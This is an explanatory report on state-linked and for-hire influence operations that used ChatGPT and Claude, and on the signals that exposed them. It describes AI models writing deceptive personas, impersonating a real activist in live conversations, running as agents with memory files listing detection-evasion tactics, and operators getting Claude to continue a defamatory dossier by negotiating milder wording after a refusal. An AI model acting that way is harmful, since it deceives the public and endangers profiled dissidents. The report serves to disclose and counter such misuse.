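The Russian operators, who were posing as Americans, chose their audience badly. In a sample from February 2024, they tried to reply to three channels twice as often as to the next ten combined. Their most frequent target was a pro-Russian channel, whose readers needed little persuading. Another of the three was presented as the channel of a conservative American veteran, but Meta had reported that it originated in Iran. The operators also seem to have exchanged private messages with a cryptocurrency scammer.

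Very few of the comments received a like or a reply. Some contained ChatGPT's refusal to write what the operators had asked for, so nobody can have checked them before posting.

### Local news in Germany, Argentina and Africa

Later operations with links to Russia or Russian speakers tried harder to look local. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on accounts that "appeared to originate from Russia" and wrote in German about that year's German election, the US and NATO. OpenAI's *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025) traced the text to X and to the Telegram channel Nachhall von Helgoland (Echo of Helgoland).

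The channel described itself as an independent, locally run German news outlet. It had only 1,755 subscribers, but OpenAI found that a German-language site in the Pravda network regularly reposted its items word for word. VIGINUM, France's agency against foreign digital interference, had already identified the Pravda network as a Moscow-linked influence operation. The reposting meant the Pravda site could credit a German source for text that had probably come from Russia.

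An X account with over 27,000 followers posted more of the output and promoted Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party. ChatGPT wrote one post calling for a "DOGE ministry", modelled on the US cost-cutting office, once the AfD took power. The operators also asked ChatGPT for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them.

Trolling Stone, an operation OpenAI reported in February 2026, has a looser connection to Russia. The operation focused on the arrest in Argentina of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. Most of the users wrote their prompts in Russian, but OpenAI traced different parts of the activity to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and with less confidence to Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI connected the Pakistani part to a for-hire actor and did not attribute any of the activity to the Russian state. Most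 of the content defended Rudnev or attacked the Argentine legal system, which suggests a private client.

In October 2025, the operators set up Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and had ChatGPT write short general news items to fill them. They then translated articles about Rudnev from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, published them on the pages and elsewhere, and generated comments underneath. They also targeted the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Fake readers complained about the description under the magazine's posts about music. Some cited an article, published under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, that supposedly refuted the magazine's coverage. A Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared. The operators of Sneer Review had also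 paired fake complaints with an article of their own.

A few regional Argentine news sites published the operation's articles. OpenAI could not determine how the operators submitted them or why the sites accepted them.

The No Bell operation, described in the same report, involved a single ChatGPT account that likely originated in Russia. Meta supplied the lead. The user wrote for audiences in sub-Saharan Africa, producing long articles and social media posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the US. Some dealt with local grievances, such as court cases over British soldiers in Kenya and a claim that the German arms maker Rheinmetall used a South African subsidiary to avoid export controls. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

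Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets published some of this output, but only one had a real following, of about 3,000. The articles did better, and many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library catalogue or in Norway's national research register, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg.

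Code for Africa, a network of civic technology and data journalism groups, checked the case independently and also concluded that Godsin does not exist. ADF Magazine reports that Code for Africa found 38 articles, which had appeared 73 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026) adds that one of South Africa's largest media groups ran the articles before other African outlets and the news portal MSN picked them up.

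Invented experts predate ChatGPT. AUBG's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* (2025) describes an investigation by the journalist Philip Obaji and Al Jazeera into more than 200 articles published in francophone Africa under the names of dead or non-existent journalists. Their evidence pointed to Wagner, the Russian paramilitary group. ChatGPT let the No Bell user produce such commentary in quantity, but editors still had to accept bylines that a short search would have discredited.

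Fish Food, a third operation in the February 2026 report, supplied text to the Russian network Rybar and to accounts with no declared connection to it.

### From an Iranian website to Iranian ministries

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) is an Iranian entity that researchers have tracked since 2018. The FBI seized its earlier web domains in 2020. By May 2024 it had a new website, and its branded accounts on TikTok and two Russian social networks had 10, 76 and 274 followers.

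IUVM's operators used ChatGPT to write and proofread long articles in English and French and to produce headlines and tags. The articles praised Iran and the Palestinians and attacked the US and Israel. According to OpenAI, the operators usually generated an article the day before publication and its tags just before it went online. The tagging was probably automated, because the first two tags on one article included ChatGPT's response message. In 2025, OpenAI reported that Storm-2035, an operation potentially linked to Iran, had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

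The Iranian users in Anthropic's September 2026 report wanted help with planning as well as writing. Anthropic banned three accounts and attributed each to a person working in or for a state propaganda body. One body was the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry and has cultural attachés abroad. Another was the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third was the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

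Claude drafted their operating manuals, campaign plans, systems for managing personas and timetables for amplifying posts. The culture ministry's user had it prepare a nine-part portfolio of international influence projects and a plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. That user described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director", which in practice meant passing off state messages as the work of foreign writers, independent news outlets or ordinary citizens who had started a hashtag.

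The operators also used Claude to turn Iranian government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, and planned to expand to 20. During the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Bina user attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings and RAND. The same user wrote messages posing as a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Other material targeted the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. The operators also kept databases of opposition figures and international officials.

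The attribution relies heavily on what the users said about themselves. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they signed up through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job. Users can lie about these details, but Anthropic also found official branding on their documents and confirmed some of their roles through public sources.

### An activist's double

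Iran's opponents also used Claude. Anthropic linked one network to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for the council's official media outlets.

In the most invasive part of the campaign, the operators impersonated a real activist on Telegram. They gave Claude about 8,400 of his posts so that it could copy his writing style, and told it in Persian that it was now this man. They then used it to help write replies in live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that an AI was involved. The impersonating accounts also sent a made-up breaking news story to more than 30 contacts at once.

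The network then analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Separately, it collected data from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside the country by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the network did this to tailor messages to each group. This data would also endanger those people if the authorities obtained it.

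The campaign's public side was more conventional. The operators used AI-generated avatars of ordinary-looking Iranians to promote a ten-point plan by the council's president, Maryam Rajavi. In early Instagram posts, they avoided naming the movement. They also replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of the 2022 protests, with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

Anthropic is less certain about who directed the activity. The users did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they followed the same playbook and referred to the movement's leaders. Anthropic considers central direction likely but says it cannot verify how much control there was.

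### The Emirati operation

In another case, Anthropic traced one user, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a standing file of instructions that set the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operation ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss body and published human rights reports the state had written. The user had Claude profile 18 members of the European Parliament and compile files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

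The user also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and required that neither speech mention the Emirates. The user borrowed the name of a real Sudanese human rights group to make the speakers seem like independent local witnesses. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its overview of trends refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The more cautious statement is safer to rely on.

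Anthropic puts the Emirati operation and the three Iranian ones in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, though it offers little evidence that their messages spread to new communities. For the Emirati operation, it cites activity across several platforms, which on its own would fit Category Two. For the Iranian operations, it cites channels sympathetic to the IRGC, whose followers may well have already agreed with the messages.

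### What stayed with people

People generally decided what to argue before they used a chatbot. The Russian articles that Doppelganger's operators translated appear to have been original compositions. No Bell's user pasted Russian-language edits and detailed feedback into the chatbot and attributed them to a manager. In the MEK network, staff correctors passed material to managers, and a committee approved it.

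Operators sometimes used chatbots to coordinate their work. The Pakistani user in Trolling Stone asked ChatGPT for help in carrying out instructions that required daily progress reports and 20 posts a day from each fake account. A Russian-speaking user used it to translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. The operators of Helgoland Bite used a chatbot to translate short messages from Russian into German, some about when to post and others about payments. The payment messages were probably meant for a German speaker, so this operation may have had paid local help.

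The networks still needed money and staff to distribute their material. One of No Bell's Facebook pages, "Kenya Watchtower", was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from an unrelated supplier. The Mashhad command room had dozens of activists who repackaged the security services' public reports under various personas, and it paid for campaigns on more than 100 channels. The Emirati user funded the accounts that amplified his material.

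In 2024, OpenAI saw operators automate only small jobs, such as posting Telegram comments or adding tags to articles. By 2026, some operators had set up models to work with less supervision. The MEK network ran Claude inside a shared agent platform, where memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. One user loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory so others could reuse it.

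The chatbot impersonating the activist took over a more sensitive task, because its replies went to people who believed they were talking to someone they knew. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked each message before it was sent.

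## How have influence-for-hire firms used chatbots?

Some of the state-linked operations relied on private contractors. The US Treasury traced Doppelganger to two Russian companies, and a for-hire actor in Pakistan did part of the work for Trolling Stone. Influence-for-hire firms sell the same kind of service to politicians, businesses or anyone else who will pay.

A client gives the firm a goal, such as making a minister look popular. The firm supplies fake people, accounts and text, and often reports how much it has posted. Anthropic calls this business influence-as-a-service and sees two attractions for clients. They don't have to build their own operation, which they may be unable to do, and they can plausibly deny involvement because anyone who traces the fake accounts will find the firm. An agency that also does ordinary marketing has some cover too, since it can do its political and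 commercial writing in the same office with the same tools.

Chatbot providers can identify an influence-for-hire firm more easily than they can identify its client, because the firm's staff write the prompts, while the contract and payments usually go through other channels. OpenAI and Anthropic have named several of the companies below but have not confirmed who was paying any of them.

### STOIC

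In May 2024 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts operated from Israel by STOIC, a political campaign management firm. OpenAI's report called STOIC a "for-hire threat actor", according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers political influence operations around the world*. OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy and the low engagement its posts received.

STOIC's staff gave the models details such as age, gender and location to generate fictional people with biographies. They then generated comments and articles. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) traced this material to Instagram, Facebook and X, and to four websites that posed as activist groups. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Meta found fake accounts posing as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. Some of the accounts replied to the operation's own posts, as Spamouflage's did.

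STOIC ran several campaigns, most of them loosely connected to the war in Gaza. Its accounts criticised UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and warned Canadians about "radical Islamists". They accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and portrayed Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. In Hebrew, they praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, and its leaders. In May 2024 the firm also began generating comments that attacked India's ruling party, the BJP, and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI disrupted some of this activity less than 24 hours after it began. The firm seems to have been preparing a campaign for Ghana as well.

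This mixture of subjects suggests that STOIC had more than one client. A client with strong views on Gaza has no obvious reason to pay for praise of a trade union federation or comments on an Indian election. The firm also moved its accounts from one subject to another. Within four days in May 2024, one X account published what looks like a post to establish its persona, then one about Canada and then one about India. Reusing accounts saved STOIC from building new ones, but it left them with strange posting histories that anyone could see.

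Much of the work was careless, though a client who only counted comments might not have noticed. When the television host Laura Ingraham posted about Donald Trump's taste in music, one of STOIC's accounts replied that Qatar was "buying up" America. Many accounts had profile pictures of nonexistent people, generated by an older kind of AI. Such faces are easy to download, yet STOIC gave the same one to several accounts, and two accounts with the same face sometimes replied to the same post.

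The firm also asked ChatGPT's models to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut. The models refused to supply personal information.

Meta banned STOIC from its services and sent it a cease and desist letter. It could send one because STOIC was a registered business with a known name, unlike most of the networks that platforms remove. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab had already exposed some of STOIC's accounts in March 2024, but STOIC acquired new ones after the platforms disabled them. The letter at least put pressure on the people buying the accounts.

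### Agencies with ordinary customers

In June 2025, OpenAI reported on accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a public relations and marketing company in Makati, Philippines. The company had not replied to a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*.

The operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, especially those involving President Marcos, and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for many comments on each theme, each up to about ten words long, in English or Taglish (a mixture of Tagalog and English). The comments praised Marcos or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte, and some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*.

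The firm had set up five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. The channels began posting in mid-February 2025 and all published the same videos with different captions. Dozens of other TikTok accounts then posted the generated comments underneath. On Facebook, the operators posted their comments under reports by established news outlets, and wrote in their prompts that they aimed to inundate the comment sections. OpenAI named the operation High Five after its five channels, many emojis and cheerful tone.

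The firm also used ChatGPT to write sales material. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for a current client and for future ones. A firm can report the number of channels and comments to a client even if the campaign persuaded no voters, so such a campaign may still be profitable. A minority of the text the accounts generated was ordinary commercial marketing.

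The Russian operation Stop News also combined political and commercial work. In *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI judged the activity consistent with that of a marketing company. The operators generated articles critical of Ukraine and France, as well as Russian advertising for businesses in and around St Petersburg. The commercial material included the welcome page of a renovation company's website and a reply to a customer review that appeared as the business's official answer. OpenAI found no sign that these businesses were connected to the political work.

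### A service that let Claude choose when to comment

Comm&Sense and STOIC used chatbots mostly as writers. Another operator gave the models more control, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic.

OpenAI described the first version in October 2024 under the name A2Z, which refers to the operation's frequent praise of Azerbaijan and its use of AI at many stages of the work. The operators reached OpenAI's models through the API, which lets software send requests without a person typing into a chat window. They used the models to manage personas, write biographies, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies. OpenAI identified about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and thought there were more. The accounts posted in at least eleven languages, and OpenAI traced the people behind them to the United States.

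The system could hold a short conversation. OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) reproduces a Turkish exchange about Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. An A2Z account told a real user that Kemalism, Atatürk's political doctrine, stood for peace and modernisation. A second user objected that Atatürk would have taken back lost territory. The account's reply was relevant and grammatical, but it only repeated that he had wanted peace and modernisation.

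The personas did not share a political position. One posed as an American liberal and criticised Trump, while several French accounts supported the far-right National Rally. Others praised Azerbaijan as an energy supplier to Europe, sometimes in reply to criticism of its human rights record, or presented the United Arab Emirates as a stable place to invest. OpenAI thought this range of positions might mean that the operation was commercial.

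In April 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned an operator who ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Its report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), describes the case as novel because the operator used Claude to decide what the accounts should do as well as what they should write.

The operator kept a structured record for each persona in JSON, a text format that software can read easily. The records tracked each persona's attributes, themes and past interactions, according to The Hacker News (2025), which quotes Anthropic's full report. With this history, a persona could stay consistent from day to day and across both platforms. When a real person posted something, Claude considered the post in light of the persona's politics and the client's aims, then chose whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it.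 If the persona was to comment, Claude wrote the comment in the persona's voice and native language. Claude also wrote prompts for two image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

The option to ignore a post can help the personas pass as human, because real people scroll past most of what they see and an account that comments on everything looks automated. It could prevent mistakes like STOIC's reply about Qatar under a post about music. The operator also instructed the personas to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

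The Hacker News reports at least four campaigns. One promoted the Emirates as a better place to do business than Europe and criticised European regulation. Others gave European audiences messages about energy security and Iranian audiences messages about cultural identity. The personas also supported Albanian figures, criticised opposition politicians in a European country that Anthropic did not name, and promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya. The personas generally expressed moderate views and tried to last rather than go viral. Anthropic says they engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this appears to count the accounts the personas approached, not the number of people who answered.

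In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same actor as A2Z. It said the detail in Anthropic's report had made the connection possible, but it did not publish the matching evidence. Both operations did, however, promote the Emirates to investors and discuss Europe's energy supply. If the same actor ran both, it is more likely to have been a commercial service, because it took up even more unrelated causes than either company had seen alone. OpenAI had banned the A2Z accounts in early June 2024, so the actor probably changed provider after losing access.

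### LKM Company's opposed rewrites

Anthropic connected the fake news sites about the Congo to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The Congolese articles were part of a much larger operation, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The operators turned a real news story into propaganda in several steps:

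1. They registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted about 70 sites on the same infrastructure, each with the appearance of an independent local newsroom.
2. They gave Claude an article by a legitimate journalist. For some of the output they skipped this step and had Claude write an original article.
3. Claude rewrote the story for a particular national audience and political slant. The operators sometimes had it rewrite one story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. They also had it add a political angle to stories that had none, or move a story to an unrelated region without its original context.
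4. Each prompt required a fixed JSON structure, web formatting, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site. Software could publish an answer in this form automatically, and the links were meant to raise the site's position in search results.
5. The operators signed the article with the name of a journalist who did not exist.
6. An X account belonging to the fake outlet promoted the article, and more than 250 other X accounts commented. Most of these commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated faces.

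American and Brazilian readers could therefore see contradictory accounts of the same event, with no sign that both came from the same office. The automation was also visible on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region.

STOIC needed a new comment for each account and subject, but LKM's prompts to Claude worked as a template. LKM needed little more than a new instruction and a new website to add another country or political position.

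### BBS Bilisim's system for Malaysia

Anthropic linked the Malaysian operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to a complete system for political manipulation. The operators presented the system to outsiders as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. In their own documents, they called it a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

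The operators built much of the system with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Its voter-profiling component drew on millions of voter records and covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. They used it to look for divisions over race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.

A second component managed the thousand or so fake X accounts. It gave each account a slow start before using it in a campaign, and regularly renewed the account's internet address and cookies, the small files through which a website recognises a returning user. An operator could set how many artificial views a chosen account should receive in total. Anthropic saw one request for a million such views for the sitting prime minister's account.

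Dashboards recorded the likes and views that the fake accounts produced. They showed a total in the millions for one senior government official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the operators' own software. A client would also have struggled to verify them, since the company that sold the engagement also generated and counted it.

The system also supplied articles to a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from 10 May 2026. Its software collected articles by legitimate Malaysian outlets, had Claude rewrite them several times and published them under invented bylines. It also took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the references to their source, so readers would have taken them for independent Malaysian reporting. This doesn't establish that Russia or China was a client, because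 the company may only have wanted free articles to fill the site.

The most damaging material was probably a set of fake intelligence dossiers containing invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations. Claude's research found nothing to support the claims about named people. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, so the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

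Another company's work combined influence with surveillance. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it connected to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user had Claude classify social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, then write briefings in formal Arabic that recommended messages to counter what people were saying.

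The S2T user also had Claude write posts for personas on both sides of Iranian politics, in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts or account names in this work and thinks the user was building a stock of personas for later. It caught the project at the pilot stage and does not believe anyone had used the names in a real operation.

### One-person operations in Kenya and Bangladesh

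Operators much smaller than STOIC also run campaigns. In Kenya, one person used Claude to write political posts in batches of exactly 50. The user supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and often drafts. Claude made the posts sound like spontaneous remarks by ordinary Kenyans and kept each within a character limit. In several sessions, it also added a button that copied the whole batch.

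Many of the posts thanked the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned increase in electricity prices. Others claimed that the United Opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election, and targeted the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta. The user had decided on all these messages before opening Claude, and used it to produce more posts and make them sound more natural.

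The same user also promoted Kenyan shops and brands under the marketing name "Elkins Marketer", using the same template word for word. One job turned a promotional announcement into a series of apparently personal tweets, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic says this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to push a message. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI shared a tip about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

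A user in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh automated more of the work. The user rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote a program, "fake_news_3.py", that repeatedly asked Claude for a batch of 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, which would be about 100 batches.

The stories, in Bengali, supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. They accused its opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting to govern like the Taliban. The user planned to livestream them in a continuous cycle to rural supporters with limited literacy, and wanted the language to be simple "so even village people understand". Other software converted the text to audio and video and scheduled the uploads to YouTube. In an internal message, the user wrote that "no one knows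 the news is fake".

### How much is known about the clients

The providers know much more about who typed the prompts than about who wanted the results:

| Operator | Client that the evidence suggests | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| STOIC | Probably several; OpenAI named none | Unrelated campaigns in different countries |
| Comm&Sense | Someone who supported President Marcos | Comments, TikTok channels and sales pitches |
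| The actor behind A2Z and the 2025 Claude service | Several clients, all outside the US according to Anthropic | Separate sets of messages for different countries |
| LKM Company | One or more customers with an interest in the conflict between the Congo and Rwanda | Articles that favoured the Congolese government |
| BBS Bilisim | Someone who supported Malaysia's government | Artificial views for the prime minister and dossiers against an opponent |
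| S2T | Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf | Language and format of the briefings |
| Kenyan marketer | Someone close to the ruling coalition | Praise for a minister and attacks on the opposition |
| Bangladeshi user | Possibly nobody | Support for the Awami League, with no evidence that it paid or gave orders |

In most of these cases, the client is inferred from who benefits, which is weak evidence. A politician's party, a donor or a business with a stake in his policies could pay for comments praising him without his knowledge. In the Kenyan case, for example, the posts praised a minister, but Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement. It also could not confirm that a state was behind the 2025 service, although the messages resembled those of state-linked campaigns.

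A firm may also produce material before it has a client. BBS Bilisim tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it succeeded. Some of the work that favoured the government could therefore have been an unpaid demonstration for a prospective client. Part of High Five could also have been a demonstration, since Comm&Sense was using its campaign to attract new business. OpenAI refers only to a "presumed" current client.

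Anthropic says that LKM changed sides according to who was paying, but Anthropic cannot confirm which customers commissioned the articles. The agency may have produced opposed versions of the same story because it had clients on both sides. It may also have wanted search traffic from readers of every political persuasion, since the links in each article were there to improve the sites' search rankings. This second explanation is hard to rule out for most of the 8,913 articles.

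The Congolese articles look more like commissioned work. They made up less than 4% of the total but typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on Rwanda. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had ties to the Congo, and the X account for its Congolese news page was the most popular in the operation. An account calling itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" also followed several of the network's accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work, and a mining company or a private supporter of the government would also have had reasons to pay for the articles.

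## Which signals exposed the accounts?

Investigators rarely have a contract or a confession, so they identify an operation from smaller traces. The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have published falls into four kinds: how the accounts behave, what the text looks like, the paperwork that operators paste into the chatbot, and traces elsewhere on the internet. The companies don't publish everything they look for. After several of its cases, Anthropic built automatic detection around the operation's "behavioral signature", which it doesn't describe, and OpenAI often gives the origin of a case only as "internal investigation". The published signals may therefore not be the ones that contributed most to exposing the accounts.

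### Accounts that don't fit their stories

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for messages in the voices of Americans. Many Americans think in Chinese and publish in English, so the language of a prompt shows only which language the writer is comfortable using. The operators also asked for messages from students, mothers, clerks and investors, which was better evidence because people giving their own opinions need only one voice.

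OpenAI used Chinese script, a finer clue than language, in a case from February 2026 that it treated as possible recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The users drafted emails from Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong company, offering paid consultations to American officials and analysts. They wrote their prompts in Simplified characters, which are usual in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong mostly uses Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were on the mainland. The sign is modest, since many people from the mainland work in Hong Kong. The users also kept mainland office hours, but these don't distinguish the mainland from Hong Kong, which is in the same time zone.

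A masked location is even weaker evidence, since anyone in China or Russia needs a VPN to use ChatGPT, including students. Two users on the same VPN server may also be unrelated customers of the same service. Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit point in two of a group of three Chinese surveillance cases. It had other reasons to connect the cases, including a shared official vocabulary and similar targets, and the VPN would have been weak evidence without those.

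Several accounts working on the same task are a stronger signal. The users in Trolling Stone, the campaign about the alleged cult leader Rudnev, were spread over several countries, but OpenAI found that different ChatGPT accounts had generated comments under a single post. Strangers with a shared interest in an Argentine court case would be unlikely to comment so often under the same articles with text from the same chatbot.

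Even then, coordination doesn't establish a political purpose. In October 2024 OpenAI described a network called Bet Bot that looked much like A2Z, the multilingual commenting operation. It invented people with biographies, analysed other users' posts on X and drafted replies, a few of them about American or British politics. The political posts had no consistent ideology and supported no single candidate. In private messages, the same personas apparently sent people links to gambling sites. OpenAI concluded that Bet Bot was a spam network that used the public comments to disguise its fake accounts. An investigator who had seen only the account behaviour and a sample of the political replies could easily have mistaken it for an influence operation.

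### Repetition and leftovers in the text

OpenAI calls one common pattern "theme and variations". Before Rwanda's 2024 election, ChatGPT accounts there generated thousands of short posts on the achievements of the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front, usually with the same two or three hashtags. OpenAI says such batches are recognisable because a short text on a narrow theme allows only a limited number of synonyms and sentence structures. A chatbot can produce more variations than a bored employee, but they become more alike as their number grows.

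Real supporters also repeat slogans, and the party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, used one of the same hashtags. The network differed in its behaviour on X, where some accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour and many accounts sometimes published the same tweet. Investigators could use the wording to find posts to examine, and the posting rate made an innocent explanation hard to defend.

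In Corrupt Comment, another case from the same report, the operators generated English criticism of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. Fake accounts posted it under tweets by the foundation's senior figures, many of which were in Russian. OpenAI could see that the replies fitted poorly because the operators had never given the model the tweets they were answering. Outsiders could see only that the replies were in the wrong language and repeated the same accusation. A careless human critic might post similar replies, but probably not from an account with no followers that was created in the same month as the others.

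Operators sometimes publish text that the chatbot addressed to them. Bad Grammar's Telegram accounts posted refusals, and the Iranian site IUVM published a response message among an article's tags. Such text is good evidence that someone pasted chatbot output without reading it. It doesn't identify the person or show an intention to deceive, because shopkeepers and students make the same mistake.

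Text that wasn't written by AI can also expose an operation. The security company Bitdefender reports on an institute called IBI that was part of a Russia-linked operation. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that IBI had published between September 2025 and May 2026 and found that 34 came from elsewhere online, some with the wrong author's name attached. The copying undermines IBI's claim to be doing research, though it doesn't prove that IBI was a front organisation. One user in the same operation had generated logos for around a dozen channels aimed at the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. Together, the channels and the institute look much more like the property of a single operator than the clients of a design agency.

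### What operators write about their own work

Work reports and sales pitches are the best evidence of intent that a provider is likely to get, because operators describe the deception in their own words. Some, like Sneer Review's performance review, also describe procedures that investigators can look for on the platforms. These documents are weaker evidence of success, since operators have reasons to exaggerate.

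The case of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, shows how investigators can test such documents. In mid-October 2025, he asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. At the end of the month, he asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report claimed that the operators had launched a set of hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

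OpenAI searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. The posts included memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farmers, both themes in the status report. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a slightly different hashtag in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel posted copies of the same video with the old and new hashtags, which suggests that the same operators had corrected their wording.

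None of these posts appears to have come from OpenAI's models, so searching for ChatGPT's text would not have found them. The link depended on a clumsy, very rare phrase that appeared in a private document and in public at about the same time, which is hard to explain innocently.

A second phrase connected the user to Spamouflage. He used "pro-Japan exhibition hall" to describe a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same words formed the logo of Revealscum, the site whose code Spamouflage's operators had debugged with ChatGPT in 2023.

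Other claims in his documents are harder to assess. He described an operation that had spread false news of the death of Jie Lijian, a Chinese dissident, with fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone. OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023, but does not attribute the account to any particular operation. Voice of America reported on the fake obituaries that October, so by 2025 anyone could have read about them and claimed credit, which makes the obituary weaker evidence than the hashtag.

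### Matching posts, page records and tips

The most direct evidence outside the provider's own records is a public post with the same wording as a chatbot's output. The provider knows when its model wrote the text, so an investigator can check that the post came later. The longer and more unusual the text is, the less likely the match is a coincidence. A match shows that the text went from a particular chatbot account to a particular post, but not who posted it, because the person who wrote the prompt may have given the output to a colleague, a client or a supplier of fake accounts.

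Four Claude accounts produced material for Russian state media. Anthropic found that a Sputnik Africa post on X matched Claude's text exactly, and it found one exact match on Telegram for the user who wrote for Moldovan audiences. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, carried related headlines with small changes. Anthropic could not determine what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Counting exact matches therefore gives only a minimum for how much of Claude's text was published, and the count probably misses more when professional editors handle the text.

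Matching also helps investigators judge an operation's popularity. Many of the comments under Sneer Review's posts might have been mistaken for public interest if OpenAI had not traced them to the network's own ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI then warned readers to treat all of the engagement figures with caution.

Platforms publish some records that anyone can check against an account's claims about itself. El Horizonte, one of the Facebook pages in Trolling Stone, claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, as OpenAI shows. All six of the operation's pages were created on 14 and 15 October 2025. A real newspaper can employ people abroad, but six supposed newspapers that start within two days of each other and have managers in the same unlikely countries are suspicious.

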